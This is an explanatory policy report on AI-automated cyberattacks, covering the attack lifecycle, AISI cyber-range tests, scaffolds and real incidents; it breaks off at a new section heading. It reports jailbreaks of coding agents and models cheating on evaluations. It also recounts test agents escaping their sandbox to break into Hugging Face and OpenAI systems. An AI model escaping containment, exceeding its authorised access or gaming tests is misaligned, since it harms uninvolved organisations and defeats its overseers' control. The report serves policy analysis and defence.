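# Policy Responses to AI-Automated Cyberattacks: Frameworks, Regulation and Defensive Capacity

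## What does it mean for AI to automate part of a cyberattack?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt or steal from a computer system without its owner's permission. Serious attacks take many steps, and until recently skilled people had to perform or direct nearly all of them. AI models that write software and operate computer tools can do a growing share of that work. Criminals and state-backed groups already use these models, and in April 2026 tests two models completed a simulated 32-step break-in without human help, according to a report by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Governments, AI developers and network defenders have responded with limits on who may use the strongest models, testing before release, new legal duties, faster software repairs, help for weakly defended organisations, prosecutions and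 diplomacy.

Which policy responses make sense depends on what the AI is doing. "Automated" can describe both a chatbot that explains a technical notice to a criminal and software that breaks into thirty organisations without human supervision.

### One intrusion, step by step

A gang wants money from Harrow Freight, an invented haulage company. The steps the gang takes to get it make up the attack lifecycle.

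The gang begins with reconnaissance, collecting what anyone can see from outside the company: staff names, internet addresses and the software running at each address. One address belongs to a server that customers use to exchange shipping documents.

Next the gang needs a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The document server has one. The server's maker found it and on 1 March published a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. Harrow Freight installs patches once a month and will install this one on 30 March. If the maker had not known about the flaw, or had not had time to fix it, the flaw would be a zero-day, and diligent patching would not have helped.

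The gang then builds an exploit, which is code or a method that makes use of the vulnerability. The patch helps the gang, because comparing the old software with the new shows roughly where the flaw was. Suppose the exploit is ready on 12 March. Harrow's exposure window, the time when an exploit exists and the system is still unpatched, is then 18 days. If AI finishes the same job by 2 March, the window grows to 28 days, even though Harrow patches on the same day.

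On 14 March the gang uses the exploit to gain entry. At first it controls one program with few rights on one machine. It finds an administrator's password left in a file and uses it to gain higher privileges. It then moves from the document server to payroll to the backups, a process called lateral movement. It copies contracts and wage records, then encrypts the company's files and demands payment to unlock them and to keep the stolen records private.

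Real intruders double back more than this, since each new machine they reach calls for fresh reconnaissance. Defenders have two standard ways of describing the sequence. The older is the kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the US defence company Lockheed Martin, set out in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*. It has seven phases in a fixed order:

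1. reconnaissance
2. weaponisation, or packing an exploit together with a program for remote control
3. delivery to the target
4. exploitation
5. installation of something that lets the intruder stay
6. command and control, a channel back to the attacker
7. actions on objectives, such as theft

Defenders use the kill chain to plan. For each phase, they list how they can detect, block or mislead an intruder, and the gaps show where to spend money. An attacker has to get through every phase, so stopping it at one is enough. Hutchins and colleagues used this to argue against fixating on zero-days, because a new exploit changes one phase and defenders can still catch an intruder who reuses old tools in the others. The argument assumes that attackers reuse tools because making everything afresh costs too much. AI puts that assumption in some doubt. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to experimental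 malware, documented by Google in 2025, that prompts a model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour.

The kill chain gives little detail on what happens after entry. It has no phase for raising privileges, and it puts Harrow's lateral movement, data theft and extortion into a single phase. MITRE ATT&CK, a free database kept by the US non-profit MITRE, is more detailed. It sorts behaviour into tactics, the aims of an attacker's actions, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. In an example from MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, obtaining credentials is a tactic and dumping them from a compromised machine is a technique. The tactics have no fixed order, because an intruder's aims change during an attack. Analysts use ATT&CK to describe incidents in the same terms and to check which techniques their sensors would detect. The October 2026 edition lists 15 tactics and 227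 techniques for business networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Sources from before April 2026 count 14 tactics, because MITRE split one in two that month.

### Advice, single steps, linked steps

A list of techniques does not show how much of the work a person did. Measuring that requires a separate scale, and three degrees of automation cover most policy questions.

At the lowest degree of automation, AI advises a person. A gang member pastes the patch notice into a chatbot, gets an explanation and some draft code, and does the rest by hand. At the middle degree, AI carries out single steps. The gang gives it the server software, gets back a working exploit, and decides what to do with it. At the highest degree, AI links steps with little supervision. The gang gives it a goal, such as obtaining the payroll records, and it works towards that goal through reconnaissance, entry and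 lateral movement while a person checks on it occasionally.

A language model on its own only returns text, so linking steps also requires a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes this loop: the model drafts a plan, picks a tool such as a web browser or a program that runs code, uses it, examines the result and decides what to do next. An agent is a model running in such a loop. The same model can work at any of the three degrees depending on its scaffold, so a rule that covers only the model will miss the part of the ability that comes from the scaffold.

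*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity. The account rated most dangerous, used by an espionage group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state, employed 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts rated medium risk. It differed in its scaffold, which let Claude run one step after another while people set the direction and ordered the final removal of data. Anthropic's own risk rating gives extra points for interfaces that allow automation, so it partly assumes that automation makes an account more dangerous, but the technique counts do not depend on the rating.

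Other papers divide the scale more finely. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) borrows the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) has five levels and puts most weight on whether a person approves each action ("in the loop") or sets limits beforehand and supervises ("on the loop"). This distinction also matters to attackers, because a gang member who has to approve every action is occupied for the whole intrusion.

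Computer worms have spread without human help for decades, but Hutchins and colleagues wrote in 2011 that antivirus software had greatly reduced that danger. They were worried about intrusions that people ran by hand. A worm repeats the same moves on every machine, so a single patch or detection rule can stop all its copies. A human intruder can adapt, but can handle only a few targets at a time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that AI agents combine the worm's reach with the intruder's adaptability. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged that AI could not reliably carry out long attack sequences. The April tests made that judgement out of date, at least for small and weakly defended networks.

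### Why the degree matters

Bengio and colleagues describe human involvement as a bottleneck on the scale of attacks. Some simple arithmetic shows how it loosens. If AI does a share *a* of the work in each intrusion, a person has to do only 1 − *a*, and the same person can run 1/(1 − *a*) times as many intrusions:

| Share of the work AI does | Intrusions one person can run, compared with working by hand |
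|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as many |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

This assumes that computing power is affordable and that the AI does the work as well as the person did. Even so, it explains why the last few percentage points matter more than the first fifty. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the espionage campaign. One operator could handle twice as many targets at 90 per cent as at 80 per cent.

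Automation changes the cost of attacks as well as the number of targets, because trained intruders are scarce and anyone can rent computing time by the hour. Mittelsteadt and colleagues forecast that, if capable models become cheap and widely available, criminal groups will be able to carry out operations that once took a state's resources, and individuals will be able to carry out some that once took a criminal group.

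Speed matters because much of defence depends on people, who have to read alerts and approve patches. Preparing an operation against a well-protected target now takes months. An attacker who needed only days would leave defenders less time for both tasks. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that organisations had months, not years, to prepare.

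Automation also affects how much skill an attack requires. A gang that gets only advice from AI still needs someone who can follow it and notice when it is wrong, but a gang whose AI links the steps of an attack may need little more than someone to state a goal. A model's contribution is usually measured as uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the best available alternative, such as free online hacking tools. Uplift depends on the attacker as well as the model. Advice may help a novice a lot and an expert very little, while an AI that links steps lets an expert do much more in the same time.

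Automating some steps of an attack helps attackers more than automating others. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes looking for bottlenecks, the stages that give attackers the most trouble, and uses expert estimates of the relative effort each stage took in past attacks. If reconnaissance takes attackers an afternoon and the exploit takes eleven days, automating reconnaissance saves them only an afternoon. A test score that counts each as one solved task doesn't show this difference.

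### Where policy can act

How much control anyone has over a model depends on how its developer releases it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its developer usually runs it on computers the developer controls and gives users access over the internet. This lets the developer apply safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The developer can neither see nor stop what people do with a model they have downloaded.

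The gang's attack on Harrow Freight offers six points at which someone could get in its way.

| Point | Who can act | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Developers, government testers | Test for dangerous abilities, train refusals, delay release | Users can strip safeguards from open-weight models |
| Access to the model | Developers, cloud companies | Check who users are, restrict some abilities, ban accounts | Attackers open new accounts or switch provider |
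| Scaffold and computing services | Toolmakers, cloud companies | Log what agents do, cut off rented machines | Attackers can use their own hardware |
| The vulnerable software | Software makers, volunteer maintainers | Find flaws first, publish patches | Owners install patches late or never |
| The target organisation | The company or public service itself | Patch, separate networks, watch for intruders, keep backups | Small organisations lack staff and money |
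| The attacker | Police, intelligence agencies, diplomats | Arrest, seize servers, impose sanctions | Some states shelter attackers |

Measures that limit the model or access to it take effect earliest and can stop an attack before Harrow hears of it. They also hinder defenders, because a request to find flaws in the document server's code looks much the same whether it comes from the gang or from the maker's security team. Bengio and colleagues warn that broad restrictions can slow the spread of defensive tools.

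No single company sees the whole attack. Model and cloud providers see the requests people send them, and network operators see what happens on their own machines. An attacker can split the work so that no request looks alarming by itself. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which dividing the writing of malicious code between two models raised the success rate from 3 per cent, when the models worked in isolation, to 43 per cent.

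Repairing software and defending the target help against attackers using any model, including open-weight ones. But the kill chain's rule that one barrier is enough becomes less reliable when attackers can easily repeat their attempts. If each attempt on Harrow has a 2 per cent chance of success, a gang whose agents make a hundred independent attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If each failed attempt also carries a one-in-ten chance that Harrow notices and shuts the gang out for good, the gang's overall chance drops to about 17 per cent (0.02/(0.02 + 0.098)). These figures are invented, but they fit the modelling that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, in which modest gains in detection sharply reduce attackers' success. The researchers sort countermeasures into delay, defend, detect and disrupt, and want governments to give detection higher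 priority.

### The public bodies involved

Six public bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union have a large part in these measures.

- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses threats, advises organisations and helps them through serious incidents. New Zealand has an agency of the same name.
- The AI Security Institute (AISI), in Britain's science and technology ministry, tests frontier models, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
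- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect the US government's civilian networks and advises the operators of essential services such as power, water and hospitals.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence for the United States and helps secure its most sensitive government networks.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates AI models and works with developers on testing methods.
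- The EU AI Office, within the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

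## How much of an attack can AI carry out in tests?

The strongest models can now take over a simulated company network from start to finish. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that did this without human help in every run that finished. Nobody was defending the network, so it is unclear how the models would fare against a security team looking for them.

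AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots and then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model could solve the expert-level puzzles. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved 73 per cent of them. But each puzzle tests only one skill. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that the puzzles are unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack and defence.

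### The 32-step network

Most of the published results come from a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network with four subnets, or separate sections, and about 20 machines. Its builders placed vulnerabilities in a chain of 32 steps that leads to control of the whole network. The model starts with access to the network. In the Harrow Freight example, the test would begin on 14 March, with the gang already on the document server.

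AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain. It caps each model run at 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) instead of setting a time limit.

| Model | Reported | Runs that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
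| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The two strongest US models at that time | July–August 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July–August 2026 | 1 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the April results, including partial progress. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. CAISI (2026) published the summer results, which come from a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

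Ten runs are a small sample, so small differences in the table mean little. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would succeed in three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) says that AISI's first report on GPT-5.5, in April, gave its score as 2 of 10. The change to 3 of 10 a few weeks later could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview is better supported, because the later version also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed to complete.

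Each attempt costs little. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro would be a poor choice for an attacker who wants the whole network, because it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

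### A harder network

A weakness of The Last Ones as evidence is that its builders put a route through it, while a real network may not have one. AISI built a series of harder ranges with advice from the NCSC, and in December 2026 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy. This range has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find a route that the designers did not intend.

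GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs on the cyber range. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

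GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also reports that a set-up mistake gave the model a head start. The mistake weakens the result somewhat, but Sol's failures suggest that the range was not easy.

AISI tested these OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public versions would not behave in the same way. The results measure what the models can do for someone who has got past the safeguards or has access without them. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other developers' models later. The NCSC has already written, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

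### How fast the tasks have lengthened

Ranges are too few and too varied to show a trend, so AISI measures the trend with a separate set of shorter tasks. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would take to complete it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates each model's "time horizon", the longest task length at which the model still succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

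AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, tracks the time horizon of the best model at each date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The longest task takes only 12 hours, so the set can no longer measure the limits of the best models' abilities. In May, AISI could not say whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The Zero Energy results do not settle this because they come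 from a different kind of test.

The estimate of 4.7 months is based on few models and few long tasks, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI calculates a similar figure for software engineering, using results from METR, a research non-profit: time horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

The token limit behind the trend matters more than these uncertainties. To keep results comparable over the years, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The trend therefore describes an attacker with little money to spend. AISI has since found that raising such limits also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

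### Which steps the tests cover

The published tests cover the attack lifecycle unevenly.

| Stage | Main test evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim, deceiving its staff | Separate studies of fraud and cybercrime | Weak for complete attacks |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Short tasks on isolated programs | Good for single flaws |
| Building an exploit | 41 real browser flaws | Good |
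| Gaining entry from outside | A consulting firm's test on a live network | Thin |
| Raising privileges, lateral movement | AISI's ranges | Strong, where nobody is defending |
| Staying hidden for weeks | Ranges without active defenders | Weak |
| Attacking industrial equipment | One simulated site | Thin |
| Extortion after takeover | Ranges that end at takeover | Weak |

The evidence on exploits comes from ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. In the joint British and American test, the strongest models were able to run code of their choice on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. In the summer of 2026, the strongest closed models had a clear lead over open-weight ones in developing exploits,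 the stage that determines how quickly an exposure window opens after a maker publishes a patch.

It is harder to judge how well AI can break into a network from outside, because The Last Ones starts after that step. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consulting firm Booz Allen, runs models against a real network and scores them on seven stages, including initial access. It found that one frontier model could complete all seven. This is some evidence that AI can break in from outside, but it comes from one firm's tests on one network.

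AISI built a range called Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial machinery. The later version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Tests on a simulated site cannot show how a model would cope with the variety of old and customised machinery in real plants.

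### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

This omission makes even a low score hard to interpret. Kimi K3 completed the range only once in ten attempts but, as in the Harrow Freight example, a low success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. It is much less useful if defenders notice failed attempts and lock the attacker out, and AISI's ranges have not yet produced a measured detection rate.

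In April, AISI planned ranges with active monitoring, software on each machine that flags suspicious behaviour, and people or systems that respond during an attack. Zero Energy has the stronger controls from this plan, but no security team was watching during the tests.

Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI used a simple scaffold for its short tasks, and on the ranges Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit. An attacker with a better scaffold and a larger token budget could get further. The tests also overstate what a model would achieve against a defended network, and nobody has measured the two errors well enough to work out their net effect.

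Scores can also mislead when models cheat, which means reaching the goal by a shortcut instead of the skill under test. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. An attacker can use any route that works, but a shortcut that exists only because of the test's design will not exist at Harrow Freight. Testers therefore have to read the run records as well as count successes.

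More realistic tests also bring new dangers. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs to compare an old range with a new one. During the comparison, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the simulation. AISI later changed the security of its test systems. Any government that wants more realistic tests will also have to pay for containment.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* sets out a broader objection from sceptics, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of damage, but a weaker reason to doubt the scores themselves, because most users of GPT-5.5 had to work through its safeguards, and real targets have defenders. If either barrier works, we would expect no catastrophe even if the model's abilities are exactly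 as AISI measured them.

### How much of the result belongs to the scaffold

All these scores measure a model and a scaffold working together. Riegler and colleagues, most of them at Norwegian research institutes, tried to separate the two. They used an open-weight model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted vulnerabilities, each of a different type. They also included harmless code that looked suspicious, to trigger false alarms in simple scanners.

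They then built a pipeline around the model. Several copies of the model, each with its own role, read the code with help from hand-written rules for finding risky patterns. A second stage ran the program on a prepared set of unusual inputs and used a standard tool to report memory errors. With seven copies of the model, the pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

Next they removed the hand-built parts: the search rules, the prepared inputs and a step that corrected the labels on findings. The model now had to produce its own inputs, and none triggered a flaw, so it found 0 of 9 by crash verification. On a more generous measure, which gave credit for pointing to the right line of code, it found 2 of 9 but correctly named the type of flaw for only one.

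| Set-up | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 9 of 9 |
| Model without the hand-built parts, judged by cited line | 2 of 9 |
| Model without the hand-built parts, judged by crashes | 0 of 9 |

The score of 9 out of 9 is a poor guide to what small models can do. Riegler and colleagues improved the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, and they acknowledge that it fits them closely. An early version scored 100 per cent by reading the answers from comments in the code. In the final version, ordinary security tools found nearly all the flaws, and another component had already caught the one credited to the model. The gap between 9 and 0 with the same model is more informative. The experiment does not show whether a larger model would close that gap by itself, because Riegler and colleagues tested only one size.

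The choice of scaffold also affects how well stronger models perform. Riegler and colleagues cite work on AgentFlow, a system that searches automatically for better scaffolds. With the model held fixed, success on a set of 89 computing tasks ranged from 20 to 80 per cent depending on the scaffold. AgentFlow also used a mid-sized open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, but the search used 192 specialised processors for a week.

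Booz Allen saw a similar effect. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the firm set nine American and nine Chinese models to break into a live corporate network unaided, and only Claude Mythos finished. When the firm gave the model ranked 15th an attack scaffold, that model matched the leader. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and uses its report to urge faster investment in AI for attack and defence, so its findings deserve some caution, though they agree with AgentFlow's.

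A separate experiment by Riegler and colleagues found that automated scoring of attempts to get past models' refusals overstated the actual harm.

These results show a problem with rules that restrict models by name. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that the government was responding to a jailbreak that consisted mainly of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government had evidence about a model given a particular request and task, but it based the restriction on the model alone. Such a rule can miss a weaker model in a good scaffold, and it can restrict a named model for an ability that users can get elsewhere.

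One could argue from the 0 of 9 result that such rules would still prevent harm by keeping the strongest models away from unskilled attackers. The pipeline took expertise and months of work to build, and an attacker without them gets almost nothing from a small model. Riegler and colleagues reply that policy is aimed mainly at states and organised criminals, who can build scaffolds, and that a published scaffold soon needs no special skill to use. Rules that name models should therefore work better against novices than against organised groups, but their effect on novices should fade as good scaffolds spread.

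Riegler and colleagues conclude that limits on model access are necessary but not sufficient. They want whoever assembles a system to assess what it can do, and developers to publish, at a minimum, their test results and the test conditions. A rule with a threshold would therefore have to state the scaffold, the token budget and the existing tools used for comparison. It would also have to require new tests when any of these changes, or when the developer updates the model under the same name, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview between April and May.

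## How do governments learn that real attacks are automated?

Governments learn that attacks are automated mainly from AI companies, which can see what attackers ask their models to do, and from investigators who recognise the traces of a known attack tool. Nobody keeps a systematic count, so the known cases are those that someone happened to be able to observe.

### Attacks with people behind them

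The best-known case is a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work under human direction. The group behind the campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, bypassed the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it against about thirty technology companies, financial firms, government bodies and essential services at the same time.

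Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe attempts to break into these organisations, so thirty is the number of targets, not successful break-ins. The percentage comes from Anthropic's own records and depends on what one counts. If people took only one action in ten, but those actions included choosing the victims and deciding what to steal, the group still needed skilled people.

In June 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, documented an earlier case, in which Russian state-backed attackers were using malware called LAMEHUG against Ukrainian targets. People built and deployed the malware, but it got its commands from a language model during the attack. Malware like this can leave evidence on the victim's machines, which may be why CERT-UA could identify it without relying on an AI company. In February 2026 researchers discovered a break-in at Mexican government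 bodies and water utilities. The attacker had used OpenAI's GPT models together with Claude, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. Neither developer's records would therefore have covered the whole attack.

Google reported in 2026 that an attacker had used an AI-developed exploit for an unpublished flaw, or zero-day. Such cases appear to be unusual, but they matter despite their small number because prompt patching does not protect against zero-days. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC said in November that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit with AI agents was new.

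By then, the largest group of known cases involved ARTEX, a free scaffold that a Chinese security engineer released in the summer of 2026. It was made for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. ARTEX works with any language model. A user states a goal in ordinary words, and agents carry out the steps from reconnaissance to data theft. The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reported that both criminals and states were using it, and that some intrusions went from target selection to privileged access in less than three hours. People still pick the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

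Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the alert, reports that attackers using ARTEX stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also compromised customers of a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 downstream organisations. The alert does not give the number of sign-in attempts that succeeded.

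The European Commission, another victim, detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) says the attack reportedly disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. It found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions, reportedly identified the attackers' AI tool as ARTEX. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) notes that the EU had never before reported a cyberattack involving an AI tool.

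### Agents that attacked without an attacker

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an AI agent inside its systems and contained it. The agent belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on cyber tasks with their refusals weakened. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations.

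The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. These figures come from OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of Astra. OpenAI first treated the incident as a security failure, but concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

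Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in the following weeks. Google was one of the last large developers to do so, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). On 18 September, it confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the protected systems of three real companies during a test in May. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that this happened because Irregular, the firm running the test, had invented a company whose name matched a real internet domain and had left internet access on by mistake. Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real, that it caused no damage and that the incident was not misalignment. Google made sure the three companies knew, and Irregular added safeguards.

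A government tester had the same problem in July, when agents in AISI's range tests acted against real people and organisations.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the developers' models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of exceptional hacking skill. They are better evidence of autonomy than GTG-1002 is, because the testers had records of what the agents did and didn't have to estimate how much of the work a human operator had done, since there wasn't one.

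These cases also show how much governments depend on disclosure. Four months passed between the Gemini test and Google's public confirmation. Hugging Face could see that an agent had broken in, but only OpenAI's investigation established that the agent had escaped from a test and was not working for a criminal.

### Official forecasts

The NCSC published a forecast in 2025 for the period to 2027 and new judgements in 2026 for the period to 2028.

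| Subject | Forecast in 2025, to 2027 | Judgements in 2026, to 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' efficiency | Almost certain to keep improving, with more frequent and intense attacks | Highly likely to gain in speed, scale and efficiency; attackers' goals unlikely to change |
| Known flaws | Attackers already exploit them within days; AI almost certain to shorten this | Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale |
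| Essential services | Realistic possibility that critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers | Highly likely that a ransomware attack on them will use AI-powered malware |
| States | Not among the main published warnings | Highly likely that China, Russia and others will use AI routinely |

The 2025 judgements come from the NCSC and from UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure*. The 2026 judgements come from the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) and from Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. Those on old technology come from a 2026 speech by the agency's head, Richard Horne, reported in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*.

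British government assessors define a "realistic possibility" as a chance of roughly 40 to 50 per cent and "highly likely" as roughly 80 to 90 per cent. The warning about essential services therefore became much firmer, although the figures are not directly comparable because the two forecasts describe different events. The later forecast concerns whether a ransomware attack of this kind will happen by the end of 2028. If investigators can recognise the malware, that is easier to check than whether critical systems have become "more vulnerable".

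The Five Eyes cyber security agencies published *The AI shift in cyber risk* between the two, on 22 June 2026. It called on organisations to act swiftly because AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a law firm's summary, the agencies had already seen AI make intrusions more efficient, and they told company leaders to treat the risk as their own responsibility and not only as a technical matter. The warning's timescale was months, whereas the NCSC's earlier forecasts had looked two years ahead.

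Attacks were slower to rise than the warnings implied. In late September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen such a rise when the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it said had begun in September.

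These statements can all be true. The rise may have taken two months to become visible, or attacks showing signs of AI may have become more common while the total hardly changed. Some of the increase could also come from better recognition, since ARTEX became widely known during those weeks. The NCSC did not publish the figures needed to distinguish between these explanations.

The NCSC's 1 December post on a "major step change" responds to AISI's Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC as calling those results "a significant step up in cyber capability". The post warns about what models can do on a test network, so it does not count as a second sighting of real attacks after the November announcement.

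Outsiders can check the published tests behind such warnings, but not all of the intelligence. The NCSC's assessment of the threat to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, comes from a team that combines classified material with industry, academic and public sources. The NCSC may therefore know of unpublished cases. But because it also draws on industry sources, an official assessment that agrees with an AI company's report is not always independent evidence.

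### Why victims cannot tell

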